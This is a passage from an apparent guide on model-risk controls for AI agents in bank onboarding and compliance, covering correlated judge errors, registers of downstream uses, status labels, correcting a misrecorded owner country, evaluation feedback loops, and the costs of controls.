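Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The judges had to decide how one sentence relates to another, a task on which people often disagree too, so unanimous errors should be rarer on questions with clearer answers.

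A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of problems on a mathematics test, about 2.5 times the predicted rate, though that result rests on only 17 problems.

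A second model can still be useful. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

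People may check an agent's output more independently than another model would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. A bank should measure how often any checker catches errors the agent has made, as well as planted ones.

### Why an advisory agent may need strict controls

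Calling an agent "internal" or "advisory" is not enough reason to apply lighter controls, because these words describe who uses the agent and how much authority it has, not the consequences of its errors. The onboarding agent only fills in a form, but one field on that form determines how closely the bank watches a customer's payments.

An agent's importance depends on the most consequential decision that relies on its output. Similarly, under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a conventional model's materiality depends on its purpose and the bank's exposure to it. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The guidance excludes agents, but a bank can apply the same reasoning to them.

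A faulty internal underwriting tool at Wells Fargo overestimated attorneys' fees for customers facing foreclosure. *A Wells Fargo Error Led to 545 Mistaken Home Foreclosures* (Reints, 2018) reports that the bank wrongly refused loan changes or repayment plans in 870 cases, about 545 of which ended in foreclosure.

Even a tool that only manages staff workload can have serious consequences. HSBC used rules to suppress alerts it considered unlikely to matter. According to the FCA, the bank found in 2011 that one rule was suppressing every alert for retail accounts in Wales. Staff reviewed the 89,000 missed alerts, and the bank had to file 1,780 suspicious activity reports.

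The bank can keep costs down by setting controls for each output rather than for each agent. For example, an owner's country may need stricter controls than a phone number from the same form.

### A register of downstream uses

To know which outputs matter, the bank needs a register of who relies on them. The entries for the owner's country might look like this:

| User | Decision | Automatic? | Contact |
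|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-rating software | Customer's rating and next review date | Yes | Head of financial crime |
| Payment monitoring | Alert threshold | Yes | Monitoring team |
| Policy-check agent | Pass or flag | Yes, for most passes | Compliance |
| Report agent | Number of owners in each country | No | Risk reporting |

Each entry should also state how accurate the value has to be and when the contact last confirmed the use. OSFI suggests that institutions map their AI dependencies to critical operations and check that their controls extend to downstream decisions.

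Monitoring can miss accounts when a bank's list of them is incomplete. An outside review in 2014 found that HSBC had no list of its correspondent banking relationships, in which it provides services to foreign banks. As a result, its monitoring system failed to identify 12,122 correspondent accounts, which had 21.6 million transactions in six months.

Some uses will be missing from the register because staff build reports and spreadsheets from whatever data they can reach. The bank can look for them in several ways:

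- Compare the register with the database's access log to find programs and people that read the field.
- Search scheduled jobs, saved queries and shared spreadsheets for the field's name.
- Put an invented customer with an unusual country in a test copy of the systems, and see where the value appears.
- Ask the people who receive regular exports what they do with them.

Exports are the hardest to trace, because the database's log doesn't record who opens the exported copy. The bank can prevent many undeclared uses by granting read permission for the field only after the new user registers a purpose.

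### Controls before a decision uses the value

A status label tells later users how much checking a value has had:

| Status | Meaning | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent entered the value | Onboarding officers' screens |
| Checked | The value passed fixed checks against its source | Provisional reports |
| Approved | A person with the right authority accepted it | Ratings, monitoring and other automatic decisions |

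Any edit to a value returns it to draft status. A calculated result takes the lowest status of its inputs, so a risk rating that depends on a draft value for country is also a draft.

The software has to enforce these labels, because a warning on a screen does not stop an automatic process. If the country entry is not approved, the rating software should hold the application rather than treat the entry as blank and continue. A blank might add no points to the risk score and make the customer look safer.

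Early checks are usually the most valuable. When Singh and Pawar compared figures with reference data after each agent, 16.2% of the planted errors remained, compared with 58.4% when they checked only the finished report. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because nothing could correct the errors found by the final check. But the check after the first agent caught 75.4% of errors, while the check before the last agent caught 10.7%.

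In about a third of the cases that the checks caught, the next agent left out the wrong figure but did not use the correct one. Software should therefore insert the corrected value instead of asking the next agent to do it.

The bank can independently recalculate the values that matter most. For example, a separate program could take the owner's country from the official register and work out the risk rating again. If the ratings differ, a person investigates.

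When there is no second source, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking a model about both a claim and its opposite. A model that answers "yes" to both "the owner lives in the UK" and "the owner lives outside the UK" must be wrong about one of them. The test misses cases where the model gets both answers wrong.

Values also need expiry dates, because owners move and companies change hands. The bank might let an approved country expire after a year, or immediately if the register shows a new owner. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which agents that added to their memory but never removed anything did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Removing contradicted entries preserved accuracy.

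Finally, the agent should pass on its uncertainty. If the form contains two possible countries, the agent can record both, and the rating software then calculates a rating for each. If the ratings are the same, the uncertainty doesn't affect that decision and the application can proceed; otherwise, an officer decides. The report agent can similarly write "212 owners in high-risk countries, with 15 cases unresolved".

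### Correcting the error and reopening decisions

Suppose that in November the company in Leeds applies for a loan, and an officer rereads the ownership form and notices the mistake. The correction might run as follows:

1. The officer marks the country as withdrawn. Automatic decisions that need it stop, and staff review the company's larger payments by hand.
2. Staff use data lineage to find what relied on the value: one risk rating, 31 payments that the policy-check agent passed, and eight monthly reports.
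3. They look for other customers with the same fault. The same version of the agent read the same form layout in 1,400 applications. Software compares each owner's country with the official register, and staff read the forms where the two differ. They find 23 more owners in high-risk countries whom the agent had placed in the UK.
4. An officer stages the correct countries and a colleague approves them. The old values stay in the log, so staff can still see what earlier decisions relied on.
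5. The bank recalculates the ratings and reruns its monitoring rules on past payments. The company becomes high-risk, and three of its payments would have raised alerts. Investigators can explain two of them but not the $60,000 payment, so the bank reports it to the authorities.
6. The bank restates October's count of owners in high-risk countries from 212 to 236. This exceeds the risk committee's limit of 230, so the committee reopens its decision to accept more such customers.

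The bank cannot reverse everything, because the $60,000 has already gone. It tells the committee and the teams listed in the register what changed, and informs its supervisor if the rules require it. It has to be more careful with the company, because UK and US laws restrict telling customers about suspicious activity reports, but it can still ask for current ownership documents. If a similar error led the bank to refuse an honest customer, that customer should get an explanation, a new decision and compensation for any loss.

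A search for other affected customers can easily be too narrow. Wells Fargo first estimated that its error had affected 625 customers, 400 of whom lost their homes. According to the radio station WFAE (2018), those figures rose to 870 and 545 after a wider review found a related calculation error. Staff should look for similar faults as well as exact repeats.

HSBC later reviewed 100,000 of 4.4 million suppressed alerts, including all those for high-risk customers, and filed 68 suspicious activity reports. Only five concerned high-risk customers, so a review limited to that group would have missed the other 63. Risk ratings are an especially poor guide to what to review when the error may have changed the ratings.

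### When decisions shape the data used to judge the agent

An agent's errors can also distort the bank's later tests of the agent. Suppose the policy-check agent examines 10,000 transactions, of which 50 break the policy. It flags 100 transactions, including 30 of the breaches, and misses the other 20 breaches. Investigators review only the flagged transactions, so the bank records only 30 breaches and the agent's detection rate appears to be 100% instead of 60%.

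If the bank then uses those records to train or test the next version, a better agent that flags the other 20 will seem to raise false alarms. The onboarding agent has the same problem if approved records become the answers in its test set. A new version that correctly read the Leeds company's form would be marked wrong for not answering "United Kingdom".

Jin and colleagues observed a related effect when models used their own verdicts as feedback. After five rounds, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were both still wrong and judged correct by the model.

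The remedy is to have people decide some cases independently. Each month, compliance staff could judge a random 1,000 of the 9,900 passes without seeing the agent's answers. They would find about two breaches on average, which implies about 20 among all 9,900. A stratified sample would give a better estimate. For the onboarding agent, officers could enter a few hundred applications from the original documents and reserve them for testing.

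Banks already use this idea in payment monitoring, where they review transactions that raised no alert ("below-the-line" testing). The FCA criticised HSBC for not completing such tests on one of its systems.

### Whether the controls cost more than the agent saves

The obvious objection is that registers, labels and repeated checks could use up all the time that the agent saves. Each bank has to compare the costs and savings for itself, and should include the errors that staff make when they do the work by hand. Here is an invented example for 10,000 applications a year, with staff time at $60 an hour:

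| | By hand | Agent with review | Agent with review and extra controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time per application | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Cost of staff time | $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of agent and controls | – | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Wrong records left | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Cost of errors at $1,500 each | $90,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $290,000 | $190,000 | $140,000 |

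The extra controls cost $40,000 and prevent 60 errors, so they save money if an average error costs more than about $667. If an error cost only $300, the agent with review alone would be cheaper. The objection therefore holds for minor fields such as phone numbers, but probably not for an owner's country.

The cost of an error is the hardest figure to estimate. Wells Fargo initially set aside $8 million for 625 customers, or $12,800 each, not counting staff time and damage to its reputation. A bank using an agent should also keep its fixed limit on serious errors, whatever the average error costs. If the agent can meet that limit only with controls that cost more than the agent saves, the bank should give it a narrower task or leave the work to people.
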